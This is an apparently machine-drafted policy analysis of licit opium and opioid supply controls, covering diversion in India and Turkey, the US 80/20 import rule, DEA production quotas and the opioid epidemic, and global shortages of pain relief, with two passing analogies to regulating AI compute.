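Nobody has directly measured how much of India's legal opium is diverted. The INCB has said only that "certain quantities" are diverted. The US State Department put the figure at 20 to 30 per cent of the crop in 2007 without explaining how it reached that estimate, and foreign diplomats in Delhi told Paoli and colleagues that the estimate was very conservative.

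Paoli and colleagues estimated that India supplied 200 to 300 tons of illicit opium in most years up to 2004, falling to 73 tons in 2005 and 56 in 2006. That would have made it the third-largest source, after Afghanistan and Burma. They averaged 30 per cent of what the government bought with the amount that farmers could have produced on all the licensed land they reported as unharvested. For 2000, the two numbers were 398 and 132 tons, which average 265.

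Neither estimate is very reliable. The first depends on the same conjecture by officials, and a rate of 10 per cent would reduce it to 133 tons for 2000. The second treats every failed crop as fraud. It gives 531 tons for 1998, the year after the strike, when some of that land may have produced nothing. But even a rate of 10 per cent would imply a large leak, averaging 78 tons a year from 1996 to 2005, slightly more than Colombia's entire illicit production.

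The fall in the unharvested share of licensed land after 2004, to 4 per cent in 2006, is also hard to interpret. The government may have tightened its checks, but it had also cut the licensed area from about 35,000 hectares in 2000 to 7,000.

### Turkey's ban and return

Turkish farmers used to produce gum as well, under weaker rules. A state monopoly bought the crop from 1938, but farmers in the permitted provinces needed no licence. Each farmer told the village leader, or muhtar, how much opium he expected to produce. The farmer could be prosecuted for delivering less, which gave him a reason to estimate low. Smugglers often paid more than the monopoly, and they also came to the village to collect.

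Estimates of the share of Turkey's opium crop that was diverted at the end of the 1960s range from 5 per cent to two-thirds, a wider spread than for India. A US government committee thought diversion had fallen from 69.5 per cent in 1967 to 26 per cent in 1971. American officials blamed Turkey for as much as 80 per cent of the heroin in the United States. Many historians consider that figure too high, but Turkey was the main source.

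Under American pressure, including threats to cut off aid, Turkey introduced licences in 1971, and later that year a new military-backed government banned opium production completely. The ban worked but was deeply unpopular with growers and with city dwellers who saw it as submission to Washington. In 1974 an elected government allowed poppies again in seven provinces, on condition that farmers left the pods uncut and sold them as straw. The United Nations helped pay for a processing plant and lobbied drug companies to buy the morphine.

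Windle describes much closer supervision in Turkey than in India. Licence holders had to live on the land and have no criminal record, and the muhtar had to vouch for them. Agricultural inspectors visited each farm at least six times and estimated its yield. Farmers could start harvesting only after the inspectors had confirmed that nobody had lanced the pods. Aircraft surveyed the licensed areas, and undercover agents went to places where the authorities suspected diversion.

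The Turkish yield check was also stricter. India set the same minimum yield for every farmer in a state, so the most productive farmers had the most opium left over after meeting it. Turkish inspectors estimated each farm's yield separately, and farmers who handed over much more or much less than the estimate had to appear in court. Growing more than the licence allowed was punished with one to five years in prison and the loss of future licences. In 1975 the authorities imprisoned 205 farmers and destroyed their excess crops. They could also destroy a whole village's crop for one farmer's offence, which gave neighbours a reason to watch each other.

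American, British and UN agencies have all reported almost no diversion since. Transform's *Opium trade in Turkey* (2017) quotes a UN drugs office statement that no country reported seizing opium from Turkish poppies between 1974 and 2003. American officials had looked hard in the 1960s and found plenty, so the lack of seizures is unlikely to mean simply that nobody looked. Turkey remained a major route for other countries' heroin, and some of its officials protected the traffickers, so the government had not become generally strict about drugs.

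Turkey changed the harvesting method, the inspections and the penalties at the same time, so it is difficult to say which mattered most. Windle's earlier study, *Poppies for medicine in Afghanistan*, attributed the success largely to the switch to poppy straw. By 2016 he was arguing that straw would not have been enough by itself, because farmers could still have lanced pods if nobody had been watching. The American figures for 1967 to 1971 partly support him. Diversion seems to have fallen while farmers were still making gum and the government was improving prices and surveillance, though it was still about a quarter of the crop in 1971. The two explanations are also compatible, because inspections work much better when a single cut pod is proof of an offence.

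Price mattered too, as the monopoly began to pay farmers a generally fair price. Straw took less work than gum, which left farmers time for other crops. Smugglers may also have lost interest in Turkey as cheaper opium became available elsewhere, notably in Afghanistan.

### Industrial growers and the 80/20 rule

Australia, France and Spain also produce poppy straw, but mostly on a larger scale. Greenfield, Paoli and Reuter (2009) report in *Is Medicinal Opium Production Afghanistan's Answer?* that India may have used up to a million people to harvest 25,000 to 30,000 hectares, whereas Australia needed fewer than 1,000 to grow about 20,000 hectares, using combine harvesters on large fields. Australian poppies grow mainly in Tasmania. Spain has authorised only one company, Alcaliber, to grow and process poppies since 1973. Inspectors in these countries have far fewer people to watch, and the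 DEA has credited Australia with "little (if any) record of diversion".

An importer concerned only with security would probably buy from Tasmania, but American law favours India and Turkey. At least 80 per cent of the raw material that American companies import, measured by morphine content, must come from these two countries (DEA, Federal Register, 2008). Australia, France, Hungary, Poland and Spain, which replaced Yugoslavia on the list in 2008, may supply the rest.

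The DEA adopted the rule in 1981, after the UN Economic and Social Council had asked importing countries to support their traditional suppliers. New producers had expanded so fast in the 1970s that the world had far too much opiate raw material. The Council wanted to limit the number of exporting countries, because fewer are easier to control, and to reward the two that had long supplied the market. Turkey had also just accepted a costly change in its farming at the request of the United States. For the same reasons, the United States grows no opium poppies.

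The cost of the rule is uncertain, and the DEA said in 2008 that it did not routinely collect price data. The two American importers, Mallinckrodt and Noramco, had lobbied against the rule as outdated, according to the Media Awareness Project's *Opium Importers Assail US Rule That Favors India And Turkey*. But prices fell while it was in force. One importer reported that Turkish concentrate, the morphine-rich extract of straw, cost $660 a kilogram in 2001 and would cost $300 in 2007, though open competition might have lowered the price further. The rule also has a large gap because it counts only morphine and so hardly restricts thebaine-rich straw. In 2006, Australia supplied 85 per cent of American thebaine, while oxycodone sales were rising rapidly.

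The rule also keeps up demand for gum. Most drug companies now prefer straw concentrate, and India's opium exports fell from about 700 tons in 1998 to 500 in 2007. The United States bought 79 per cent of the 2007 exports. The rule therefore supports the exporter with the worst record of diversion, even though it was meant partly to prevent diversion. American companies still want some gum, and a 2026 Federal Register notice includes one firm's application to import raw opium.

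Ending the rule could make things worse, though, if Indian farmers kept growing poppies without licences. This may have happened in 2007, when India had cut its licensed area to 6,269 hectares and reported destroying 7,753 hectares of illegal poppies. It had not reported destroying more than 248 hectares in any year of the preceding decade. The figure fell to 595 the following year, so the 2007 figure may have been an anomaly.

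### Indian policy in 2025 and 2026

India now runs two licensing schemes, one for gum and one for uncut straw, and the Central Bureau of Narcotics lists separate rules for each. About 121,000 farmers were eligible for licences in 2025–26, up 23.5 per cent, according to Outlook Business' *Govt announces annual licensing policy for opium poppy cultivation*.

The government suspended straw growers who had delivered less than 800 kilograms per hectare in the previous season. Those who had reached 900 kilograms could switch to gum as a reward. Growers evidently value a gum licence more, but it is an odd reward if the aim is to prevent diversion, because it moves the most productive farmers to the method that makes diversion easiest.

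India now sets the minimum yield for gum in kilograms of morphine per hectare, so a farmer gains nothing by adulterating the gum to make up the weight. The threshold was 4.2 kilograms in 2024–25, and The Secretariat's *Cash Crop Conundrum* reported that farmers would have to reach 5.9 in 2025–26 to keep their licences. But the October 2026 policy accepted 4.4 kilograms for the 2025–26 season, according to the Free Press Journal's *MP's Mandsaur Opium Farmers Get Relief* (2026), and the 5.9 requirement now applies to the 2026–27 harvest.

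On the standard plot of a tenth of a hectare, a farmer must deliver 440 grams of morphine under a threshold of 4.4 kilograms per hectare, and 590 grams under one of 5.9. The higher threshold would therefore reduce what a productive farmer could hold back by 150 grams. The new policy also lets farmers grow poppies on leased land, according to Chundawat's *New Opium Policy 2026-27* (2026). The minimum is still as much a political decision as a technical one. A local member of parliament called the policy farmer-friendly, but within a week growers rallied in Neemuch to demand different morphine limits, the return of old licences and a price of 100,000 rupees a kilogram, according to the Free Press Journal's *MP's Neemuch Sees Massive Farmers' Protest Against Opium Policy 2026-27* (2026).

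### The plan to license Afghan opium

India struggled to control its poppy crop despite having a functioning government in the districts that grew it. A plan for Afghanistan would have tried licensing where the government had much less authority. The Senlis Council's *Feasibility study* (2005) examined whether Afghan farmers could grow opium legally for medicine. The Council, a European think tank, then developed a scheme called Poppy for Medicine. Villages would grow poppies under licence and jointly own factories in each district, which would turn the opium into morphine tablets for sale at home and abroad. Village leaders would prevent cheating, with help from the police. The Council argued that this would give farmers a legal living and supply cheap painkillers to poor countries that lacked them.

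Greenfield and colleagues thought the plan would fail even if the tablets were good. Illegal poppies covered only about 3 or 4 per cent of Afghan farmland, so farmers had ample land to grow as much again for traffickers, and the police would have had to tell legal fields from illegal ones. Traffickers could outbid the legal buyer, as they did in India, where the legal price was at most a third of the illegal one. The village leaders who were supposed to stop the traffickers often sponsored the trade, and some police officers were accused of profiting from it.

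The Council answered that Afghan villages had stronger local controls than Indian ones and would gain more from staying legal. No one had tested this, and the strength of those controls was part of the problem, since village leaders had used land and credit to tie farmers to the opium trade. Poppy straw would have been safer than opium gum, but it needed a central processing plant and reliable inspectors, and it offered less work in a country with abundant labour.

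The legal market was also too small to absorb Afghanistan's output. Greenfield and colleagues estimated that, if other producers held their output steady, the legal trade would be about 92 tons of morphine equivalent short by 2014. That was only 13 per cent of the some 690 tons Afghanistan was producing each year. The Council replied that official figures understated demand because regulation kept consumption down in poor countries. Greenfield and colleagues accepted that many patients there went without opioids, but pointed out that a cheaper supply would not remove restrictive laws or train doctors. Afghan officials worried about how to decide who would get the few licences available.

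No government tried the plan, so the objections to it are untested. The experience of India and Turkey gives them some support, because both countries controlled their poppy districts much more firmly than Kabul did, and only Turkey stopped the leak. Later events in Afghanistan also suggest that Kabul mainly lacked authority over the fields. The Taliban banned opium in 2022, after retaking the country, and production fell by 93 per cent, according to an Indian government report described in *After heroin, pharmaceutical opioids emerge as dangerous trend in Punjab* (Bajwa, 2026). However, a total ban is easier to enforce than a licensing system, because every poppy field is illegal and inspectors don't have to weigh the harvest.

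## United States production quotas and the opioid epidemic

American opioid pills were mostly diverted after licensed companies had made and shipped them and licensed doctors had prescribed them, whereas Indian farmers diverted opium before the state took possession of it. The United States had a national limit on production and a database of where the pills went, yet the legal supply became a major cause of addiction and death. More than 300,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses from 2000 to 2017, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019). That total includes deaths from heroin and illicit fentanyl, but nearly 80 per cent of people who began abusing illicit opioids in the 2000s had started with a prescription opioid.

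### The closed system

The U.S. Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act in 1970. The act has five schedules, which work differently from the treaty's four. Schedule I is for drugs with no accepted medical use, and Schedule II is for the most tightly controlled medicines, including oxycodone, morphine and amphetamine.

Almost everyone who makes, imports, distributes, prescribes or dispenses a controlled drug must register with the DEA, which had about 1.7 million registrants in the late 2010s. Drugs may pass only from one registrant to another and finally to a patient. Officials call this the closed system of distribution.

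For drugs in Schedules I and II, the DEA also sets three kinds of quota each year. The aggregate production quota caps how much of a drug all manufacturers together may make. Individual manufacturing quotas divide that amount among the companies that make the drug in bulk, and procurement quotas limit how much of the bulk drug other companies may buy to turn into tablets. The DEA office that sets these quotas also prepares the country's estimates for the INCB, so the international ceiling isn't an independent check on the domestic one.

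Alongside the quotas, about 1,100 manufacturers and distributors must report their stocks, purchases and sales to a database called ARCOS, the Automated Reports and Consolidated Orders System. They must also tell the DEA about suspicious orders, meaning orders of unusual size or that depart from a customer's normal pattern. ARCOS tracks drugs only as far as the pharmacy. Separate state databases record which doctor prescribed what to which patient, and some states restrict federal access to them.

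If a registrant breaks the rules, the DEA can issue an order to show cause. This starts a hearing that may end in the loss of the registration, but the registrant can keep trading in the meantime. If the public is in imminent danger, the agency can issue an immediate suspension order, which stops the business at once.

### Amphetamines in the 1970s

The quotas had an early success with stimulants. In the 1960s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimated that American companies were making 8 billion amphetamine tablets a year and that at least half went to the illicit market. King warned in *The Drug Hang Up, America's Fifty-Year Folly* that such figures were easy to inflate. But the drugs were easy to get. In 1969 the journalist Susanna McBee visited a series of doctors she had never met and collected hundreds of pills, sometimes before she had said a word, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

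In 1971 the government moved amphetamines to Schedule II, which brought them under the quotas. Legal production of methamphetamine quickly fell by 90 per cent, according to The Daily Yonder's *Home Cooked, Ep. 2*, and casual prescribing for weight loss ended. But demand persisted, and biker gangs began to supply methamphetamine. The political scientist Nachlis (2018) describes federal efforts to regulate popular psychiatric drugs from the 1940s to the 1980s as largely unsuccessful.

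The government changed the schedule and the quotas together, so the fall in production can't be credited to the quotas alone. But to make a cut that large, officials had to decide that most existing prescribing did not meet a real medical need. It took them many years to make a similar judgement about oxycodone.

Schedule II drugs can be supplied in large quantities. Doctors now widely prescribe stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and the DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) initially allowed 51 tons of one stimulant, lisdexamfetamine, slightly more than the quota for oxycodone.

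### The growth of the oxycodone quota

Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin in 1996 as a slow-release form of oxycodone for chronic pain. Each tablet held a large dose, and crushing it released the whole dose at once. OxyContin prescriptions for pain unrelated to cancer rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002.

The DEA granted Purdue's first request for a procurement quota, but when it noticed sales climbing, it demanded more evidence from the company, and in 2002 it set the oxycodone quotas at lower levels. Officials told government auditors that they struggled to find a quota that would supply patients without also supplying abusers. After that, the agency let the quota rise for more than a decade.

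| Year | Aggregate production quota for oxycodone (kg) |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 34,482 |
| 2013 | 153,750 |
| 2014 | 149,375 |
| 2015 | 141,375 |
| 2016 | 139,150 |
| 2017 | 101,500 |
| 2018 | 95,692 |
| 2026 (for sale, initial quota) | 50,238 |

The 2013 quota was about four and a half times the 2002 quota, an increase of 346 per cent. According to the revised text of the Inspector General's review, the quota rose *to* more than 400 per cent of its earlier level, but some accounts mistakenly give the increase itself as over 400 per cent.

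Another widely repeated figure from the review, 71 per cent annual growth in the rate of opioid overdose deaths from 2013 to 2017, is almost certainly wrong. It would mean a more than eightfold rise in four years, but the review elsewhere reports only a fivefold rise from 2000 to 2017, from nearly 3 deaths per 100,000 people to 15. The 71 per cent probably describes deaths from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl.

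### Why the quota did not bind

When the DEA sets a quota, it considers manufacturers' sales in the current year and the previous two, the trend in those sales, inventories, the amounts companies have requested, and the FDA's forecast of medical use. All of these except inventories tend to rise when people buy more of the drug, whatever they want it for.

Suppose a dishonest clinic writes a prescription for someone who will resell the pills. A pharmacy fills it and orders more stock. The distributor then buys more from the manufacturer, who reports higher sales and asks for a larger quota. By the time the request reaches the DEA, it looks the same as one based on cancer patients. Roughly:

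next year's quota = (medical use + diverted sales) × (1 + allowance for growth)

In a hypothetical case, patients need 100 kilograms of a drug every year, and diversion grows from 10 kilograms in the first year to 18 in the second and 28 in the third, so total sales are 110, 118 and 128 kilograms. If officials set each quota 10 per cent above the previous year's sales, they allow 121 kilograms in the second year and about 130 in the third. Sales stay below the quota in both years, even though diversion has almost tripled.

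This account is an inference from the way the DEA sets quotas, and no rule required officials to treat diverted pills as medicine. The regulations already let the administrator consider "any relevant factor", including diversion. But the DEA had no separate measure of how much oxycodone patients needed, so it was hard to defend a quota far below actual sales. An AI ban would have the same problem if the regulator based each licensed company's computing allowance on what the company used or requested the year before.

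Much of the extra demand also fell outside the legal definition of diversion. Many of those 6.2 million prescriptions came from doctors who believed Purdue's marketing and went to patients who took the pills as directed. Some of those patients became addicted even though none of their pills left the closed system.

### What the shipping records contained

A national quota limits only the total supply, so it also cannot identify a bad pharmacy. ARCOS and the suspicious order reports were supposed to do that. After a court released part of the ARCOS data in 2019, the Washington Post found that companies had distributed 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills in the United States from 2006 to 2012.

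The reporter Eric Eyre had already found some of the most extreme cases for the Charleston Gazette-Mail in 2016. In two years, wholesalers sent nearly 9 million hydrocodone pills to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of 392 people. The pharmacy received more than 11,000 pills a year for every resident, so most of its customers must have come from elsewhere. Yet this was only about one in every 2,400 of the pills distributed nationally in an average year. A regulator could have cut the national quota by a tenth without reducing Kermit's supply, but anyone who compared the pharmacy's orders with the town's population would have seen the problem.

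The DEA lacked the timely and complete data it needed to make that comparison. Some companies reported to ARCOS monthly and others quarterly, so investigators waited until the following year to analyse a full set of data. They prepared their 2017 lists of suspicious buyers in 2018, and would not spot a problem that emerged in 2018 until 2019. ARCOS also left out nine opioid compounds, including tramadol, which Florida's medical examiners had detected in 949 fatal overdoses.

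The DEA kept worse track of suspicious order reports. About 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had to file them, but the central database created in 2008 held reports from only eight, which had special agreements to send them to headquarters. Regulations required the other companies to report to local DEA offices, but the agency could not find those reports when the Inspector General asked to see them. It is therefore hard to know how many companies failed to report and how many reports the DEA lost.

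### Who was to blame

Axios' *DOJ watchdog slams DEA for approving large surge in opioid production* (2019) reports that drug companies facing thousands of lawsuits from cities and other communities argued that they had produced only what the DEA permitted. This is true, but a quota is a maximum that companies do not have to reach, and it does not excuse them from telling the truth about their products. In 2007 Purdue and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin and paid $634 million.

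The DEA rarely investigated doctors, dentists and pharmacists before registering them, and normally accepted a valid state licence as enough. Applicants had to disclose any past misconduct, but several investigators said they did not check the answers of those who disclosed nothing. Registrants who lost their registration could apply again the next day. One dentist had surrendered his registration twice and had a 25-year history of substance abuse, but the DEA gave him a new one because its lawyers considered his offences too old to justify refusing him.

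Headquarters also judged local offices on whether they completed a fixed yearly programme of inspections. One manager's team got 134 registrants to surrender their registrations in a campaign against pharmacies selling large numbers of pills. She felt her superiors did not appreciate the work because it was not part of the yearly programme.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General was reviewing the DEA, so it found more fault with the agency than with the industry. Distributors knew their customers and had a legal duty to question unusual orders. They could see the problem in Kermit sooner than the DEA, which had to wait for their reports. But each distributor lacked its rivals' sales figures, so a pharmacy could make its total purchases harder to notice by spreading its orders among several suppliers.

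Some doctors and pharmacists took part in the trade. In 2011 and 2012, two DEA operations against Florida "pill mills", clinics that supplied painkillers with no legitimate medical purpose, led to 118 arrests and the closure of at least 40 pain clinics. Such clinics explain how so many pills reached the illegal market with valid paperwork, though they cannot account for the whole rise in prescribing.

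Much of the public criticism has focused on the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act, which Congress passed in April 2016. The law required the DEA to show a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious injury or drug abuse before it could immediately suspend a registration. A former acting head of the DEA said the agency could not meet this standard if the alleged harm had happened a year earlier. The law may well have weakened enforcement after 2016, but it can't explain the earlier fall in the DEA's immediate suspension orders, from 59 in the 2011 fiscal year to 5 in 2015.

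The earlier fall in suspension orders has several possible explanations. The Florida operations had inflated the numbers for 2011 and 2012, and accounted for many of the 65 orders issued in that state from 2010 to 2012. But the DEA issued only one more there in the next five years. In 2012 a federal judge criticised the DEA's evidence against Cardinal Health, a large distributor, but eventually ruled in the agency's favour. A manager involved in the case said the use of suspension orders slowed afterwards. Relations between the DEA's investigators and its lawyers were also so poor that investigators became reluctant to bring cases.

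Slow hearings made this worse. From 2010 to 2017, the head of the DEA took an average of 302 days to make a final decision after a judge's recommendation. A registrant who had received only an order to show cause could keep dispensing opioids until that decision.

### Allowing for diversion

The DEA made its first large cut in 2017, when it reduced quotas for oxycodone and most other controlled drugs by about a quarter. It did this under existing regulations, without needing new powers. A rule that took effect in August 2018 then listed diversion among the factors the agency could weigh when setting quotas. Later that year Congress went further with the SUPPORT Act, which requires the agency to estimate diversion of five opioids (fentanyl, oxycodone, hydrocodone, oxymorphone and hydromorphone) and make "appropriate" reductions in their quotas.

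The method appears in the DEA's proposal for 2026, published in the Federal Register (2025). The agency asked the states for data on three warning signs, or "red flags":

- patients who received opioids from three or more prescribers within 90 days
- daily doses equivalent to more than 240 milligrams of morphine
- patients who paid entirely in cash

Thirty-one states and three territories replied. The DEA calculated the percentage of people who had received a prescription with at least one red flag, projected that percentage to 2026 and multiplied it by forecast national sales. For oxycodone, the result was 302,819 grams. The agency then added 43,978 grams for thefts and losses in the supply chain, for a total of 346,797 grams.

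The estimated diversion of oxycodone is 0.7 per cent of the 50,238 kilograms that the DEA allowed for sale. For hydrocodone the share is about 0.5 per cent. Either diversion from the legal supply is now very small or the estimation method misses most of it.

The DEA's method may have made its estimate too low. According to the notice, the DEA calculated the red-flag percentage from the whole population of the states that replied, although only some of those people take opioids. In a state of one million people where 50,000 use oxycodone and 5,000 of them have a red flag, the flagged group is 10 per cent of users but only 0.5 per cent of the population. If the DEA multiplied sales by the second figure, its estimate would be 20 times too low. The error would be larger still if flagged patients receive larger amounts than other users, as they probably do.

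Patients complained of the opposite error, since people also change doctors when theirs retires and pay cash when they lose their insurance. The DEA replied that such cases would be few and hardly affect the total.

The allowance for diversion can't explain much of the recent quota reductions. The DEA cut the oxycodone quota by more than 6 per cent for 2026 (Anson, 2026, *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise Move*). It had found that medical use of seven opioids fell by an average of 10.6 per cent in 2024, and it expected the decline to continue. The quota followed sales up before 2013 and now seems to be following them down. It is about a third of its peak but still nearly 50 per cent higher than in 2002.

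ARCOS has improved more slowly. In March 2025 the DEA asked about 700 companies to report monthly instead of quarterly, but the change was voluntary. Manufacturers and distributors can now look up ARCOS data, which makes it harder for a pharmacy to hide large orders by splitting them among suppliers.

### Heroin, fentanyl and shortages

Critics of tighter controls argue that people who could no longer get pills turned to heroin and then to illicit fentanyl, which are more dangerous. There is good evidence for the switch to heroin. In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) found that heroin deaths then rose faster in states where more people had been misusing OxyContin. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) estimated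 that additional heroin deaths cancelled out the reduction in deaths from prescription opioids.

Compton, Jones and Baldwin (2016) disagreed in *Relationship between Nonmedical Prescription-Opioid Use and Heroin Use*. They pointed out that heroin use was already rising before most of the new restrictions, that heroin had become cheaper and easier to find, and that most people who misused prescription opioids never moved on to heroin.

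None of these studies tested the effect of the quotas, but quota cuts are unlikely to have started the shift, because heroin deaths began to rise sharply around 2010, when the oxycodone quota was still growing, and the first large cut came seven years later. That cut could still have pushed some people towards fentanyl, as could the decline in prescribing. Opioid prescriptions fell by more than 36 per cent between January 2017 and August 2019, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019). Acting late probably did more harm than acting early would have, because by 2017 many more people were dependent on opioids and a cheap illicit supply was available.

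The evidence on shortages is also mixed. The DEA received 5,044 comments on its proposed quotas for 2026, many from patients who had visited several pharmacies to fill a legitimate prescription. The DEA replied that the FDA listed no nationwide shortage of oxycodone or hydrocodone. Premier (2025), a healthcare company, warned that lower quotas could worsen shortages of injectable opioids for hospitals. The agency replied that injections use less than 5 per cent of the relevant quotas, so factory problems are a more likely cause.

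Some of the scarcity may come from distributors. Commenters said that wholesalers had limited pharmacies' orders since the national opioid lawsuits were settled, and that a pharmacy that ordered more could lose its supplier and struggle to find another. Some pharmacies were reportedly unwilling to order enough even for hospice patients. A patient can therefore go without a drug even when the national quota has not been used up. The DEA said only that its quotas do not impose limits on pharmacies' orders.

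The case against the quotas is stronger for ADHD drugs. In October 2025, as a shortage entered its third year, the DEA raised the year's quota for d-amphetamine, the main ingredient of Adderall, from 21.2 to 26.5 million grams. Filter's *DEA Raises Adderall Production Quotas for the First Time* reports that the agency denied that medical demand exceeded the quota and said the increase was for developing new products. Manufacturers blamed the shortages on factors including rising demand, a lack of active ingredients and their own business decisions.

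A quota based on sales can also make a shortage last longer. If a pharmacy can't fill a prescription, the missing sale lowers the figures officials use to set the next quota, just as a diverted sale raises them. The DEA also consults the FDA and considers stocks and reported shortages, which should limit the error, but it has had to revise its quotas. In January 2026 it said that its opioid quotas would meet all legitimate needs for the year. On 10 November it adjusted the quotas for one of those opioids, hydromorphone, and several ADHD drugs under the part of the law that deals with shortages. The DEA (2026) also lists notices proposing quotas for 2027 and, on 25 November, further changes to those for 2026.

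In *Fixing the controlled substance quota system* (September 2026), the health economist Wosinska argued that Congress should have the FDA set the quotas. The FDA knows more about medical need and already supplies the forecasts. But its forecasts also depend on what doctors prescribe, so changing the agency would not by itself stop the quota from rising with another wave of bad prescribing.

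## Patients without morphine and researchers without permits

Even with those shortages, the United States is one of the best-supplied countries in the world. The INCB treats 200 standard daily doses of opioids per million inhabitants per day as minimally adequate. The United States used 27,709 and Namibia 92, according to *INCB recommends increased morphine production for palliative care* (2025), a summary by IDPC, an international network of drug policy organisations.

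Patients worldwide used 33,547 kilograms of morphine directly for palliative care, the treatment of pain and other symptoms in serious illness. About 14 per cent of that, 4,750 kilograms, went to low- and middle-income countries, where more than four-fifths of the world's people live. Rich countries therefore received roughly 30 times as much per person as the rest of the world. The Board estimates that raising every region to the minimum would take at least 43,000 kilograms a year, about a quarter of the morphine manufactured in 2023.

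### How large the gap is

In 2017 the Lancet Commission on palliative care and pain relief, a group of experts convened by the medical journal, proposed a way to compare need with supply. It measured need as "serious health-related suffering" and converted the opioids that countries received into equivalent amounts of morphine, because a kilogram of fentanyl treats far more pain than a kilogram of codeine.

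Later articles disagree about how much of the world's opioid supply reaches the poorest countries. *Access to palliative care* puts the supply at 298.5 tonnes a year in morphine equivalent, averaged over 2010 to 2013, and says that only 0.03 per cent went to low- and middle-income countries. That would be about 90 kilograms. But it also says that rich countries consume 94 per cent of the world's opioids, which leaves 6 per cent for everyone else, so the smaller figure probably describes low-income countries alone. *Challenges for Developing Palliative Care Services in Resource-Limited Settings of Kazakhstan* says that low-income countries received 1 per cent of 380 tonnes, or 3,800 kilograms, which is about 40 times as much. Even that amount is tiny for countries with hundreds of millions of inhabitants.

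According to *Access to palliative care*, Haiti receives an estimated 1 per cent of the pain relief it needs and Kazakhstan about 10 per cent. A Kazakh palliative care association found that up to 95 per cent of cancer patients who died in the country had not received adequate pain treatment.

*Opioids for medical use*, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), reports that the global supply of medical opioids more than doubled between 1998 and 2024, although it peaked around 2013. But only 29 per cent of the opioids consumed in 2024 were kinds used exclusively for moderate to severe pain, and another 34 per cent were preparations often used in cough syrup. In October 2025, a UNODC official told a meeting of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs that 86 per cent of the world's people live in countries with limited access to pain relief and palliative care, according to CND Blog's *CND Thematic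 Discussions on the Implementation of All International Drug Policy Commitments* (2025).

### Why patients go without

The UN Information Service in Vienna reports that, in the Board's view, supplies of opium and poppy straw exceed demand. The Board thinks patients go without morphine partly because national estimates may not reflect what they need.

A supply of raw material does little by itself to get painkillers to patients. India grows opium legally, but South Asia has the lowest medical consumption of opioid painkillers of any region. *Oral Morphine Use in South India* reports more than a million new cancer cases a year in India, with deaths equal to 68 per cent of new cases, and estimates that up to 80 per cent of patients with advanced cancer develop significant pain. Together, these figures imply that more than half a million people a year may die of cancer after suffering significant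 pain. Many of them never reach a palliative care service, and the services often run out of morphine. *Situational analysis of the quality of palliative care services across India* surveyed palliative care centres and found that more than 80 per cent could not guarantee their patients an uninterrupted supply of oral morphine.

The price of opioids explains less of the shortage than one might expect. Adequate pain relief for a child costs less than a dollar a day, according to the article on Kazakhstan, yet doctors there avoid giving children opioids. Specialised hospital care costs more, and *Access to palliative care* lists that expense among the obstacles in poorer countries, along with missing clinical guidelines, governments' low prioritisation of palliative care, and exaggerated fear of opioids among doctors and patients. Many developing countries also have regulations that prohibit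 prescribing opioids. The 1961 Convention does not stop doctors from prescribing morphine, so these countries have chosen to go beyond the treaty.

The treaty contributes most directly to morphine shortages when a government's estimate is too low, but a low estimate restricts supply only when consumption comes close to it. Suppose a country needs 1,000 kilograms of morphine, files an estimate of 300 and consumes 60. The estimate would limit it to 30 per cent of its need, but it is meeting only 6 per cent, so raising the estimate to 1,000 would change nothing until hospitals ordered more. If the country were consuming 295 kilograms, the estimate would be the immediate obstacle, and the government could raise it by filing a supplementary estimate.

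In *Calculating worldwide needs for morphine for pain in advanced cancer*, Clark, Crowther and colleagues (2022) compared the morphine needed by people dying of cancer with the amounts governments estimated and the amounts consumed, at five-year intervals from 1997 to 2017. They point out that the INCB reports rising access to morphine without reporting need, so its figures can't show whether a growing share of patients gets relief.

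The treaty can't be the main explanation for the gap between countries, because nearly all of them have joined it. By the measure used in the article on Kazakhstan, Germans use 480 milligrams of opioids per person and Kazakhs use 1.3. The *Situational analysis* links the availability of morphine to a country's income, health and education, and to how far its health system includes palliative care. But the treaty's paperwork is probably harder for poor countries to handle. A health ministry with a handful of pharmacists has to estimate demand, issue import certificates and file returns much as a large ministry does, for a far smaller quantity of drugs.

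The treaty's sanctions also encourage caution. A country can face an embargo for importing too much but faces no penalty for requesting a tenth of what its patients need. The Board tries to correct this with training in how to calculate estimates, which officials from 154 countries have used. An AI regulator could develop the same bias if it were held responsible for every leak but nobody counted the useful work it refused to permit.

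Research on the subject is also lopsided. *Towards opioid access without excess* reports that almost 95 per cent of the available medical evidence comes from high-income countries, which have about 15 per cent of the world's population. About 90 per cent of the literature on opioid medicines focuses on misuse and related harms. This imbalance makes it hard to say how much of the shortfall each cause explains. The attempt to separate the treaty's effect from that of national law rests mostly on comparisons like the one between Germany and Kazakhstan.

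### Studying a Schedule I drug

American law puts heroin, LSD and most cannabis in its own Schedule I. Making, dispensing or possessing them is illegal except in federally approved research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026). To study these drugs, a scientist must register with the DEA under stricter terms than for Schedule III drugs and follow rules meant to prevent abuse and diversion. The scientist also needs a lawful source, and the DEA limits how much of each Schedule I drug can be made for research each year.

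The permitted quantities can be tiny. Nitazenes, a family of very potent synthetic opioids, made up 0.0000002 per cent of the controlled opioids used legally worldwide in 2024, and UNODC says this use was mainly for research.

A 2022 law, the Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research Expansion Act, added special procedures for approving cannabis studies and for licensing people to grow the plant for them. These rules will still apply if the government moves all cannabis to Schedule III, which may limit how much rescheduling helps researchers.

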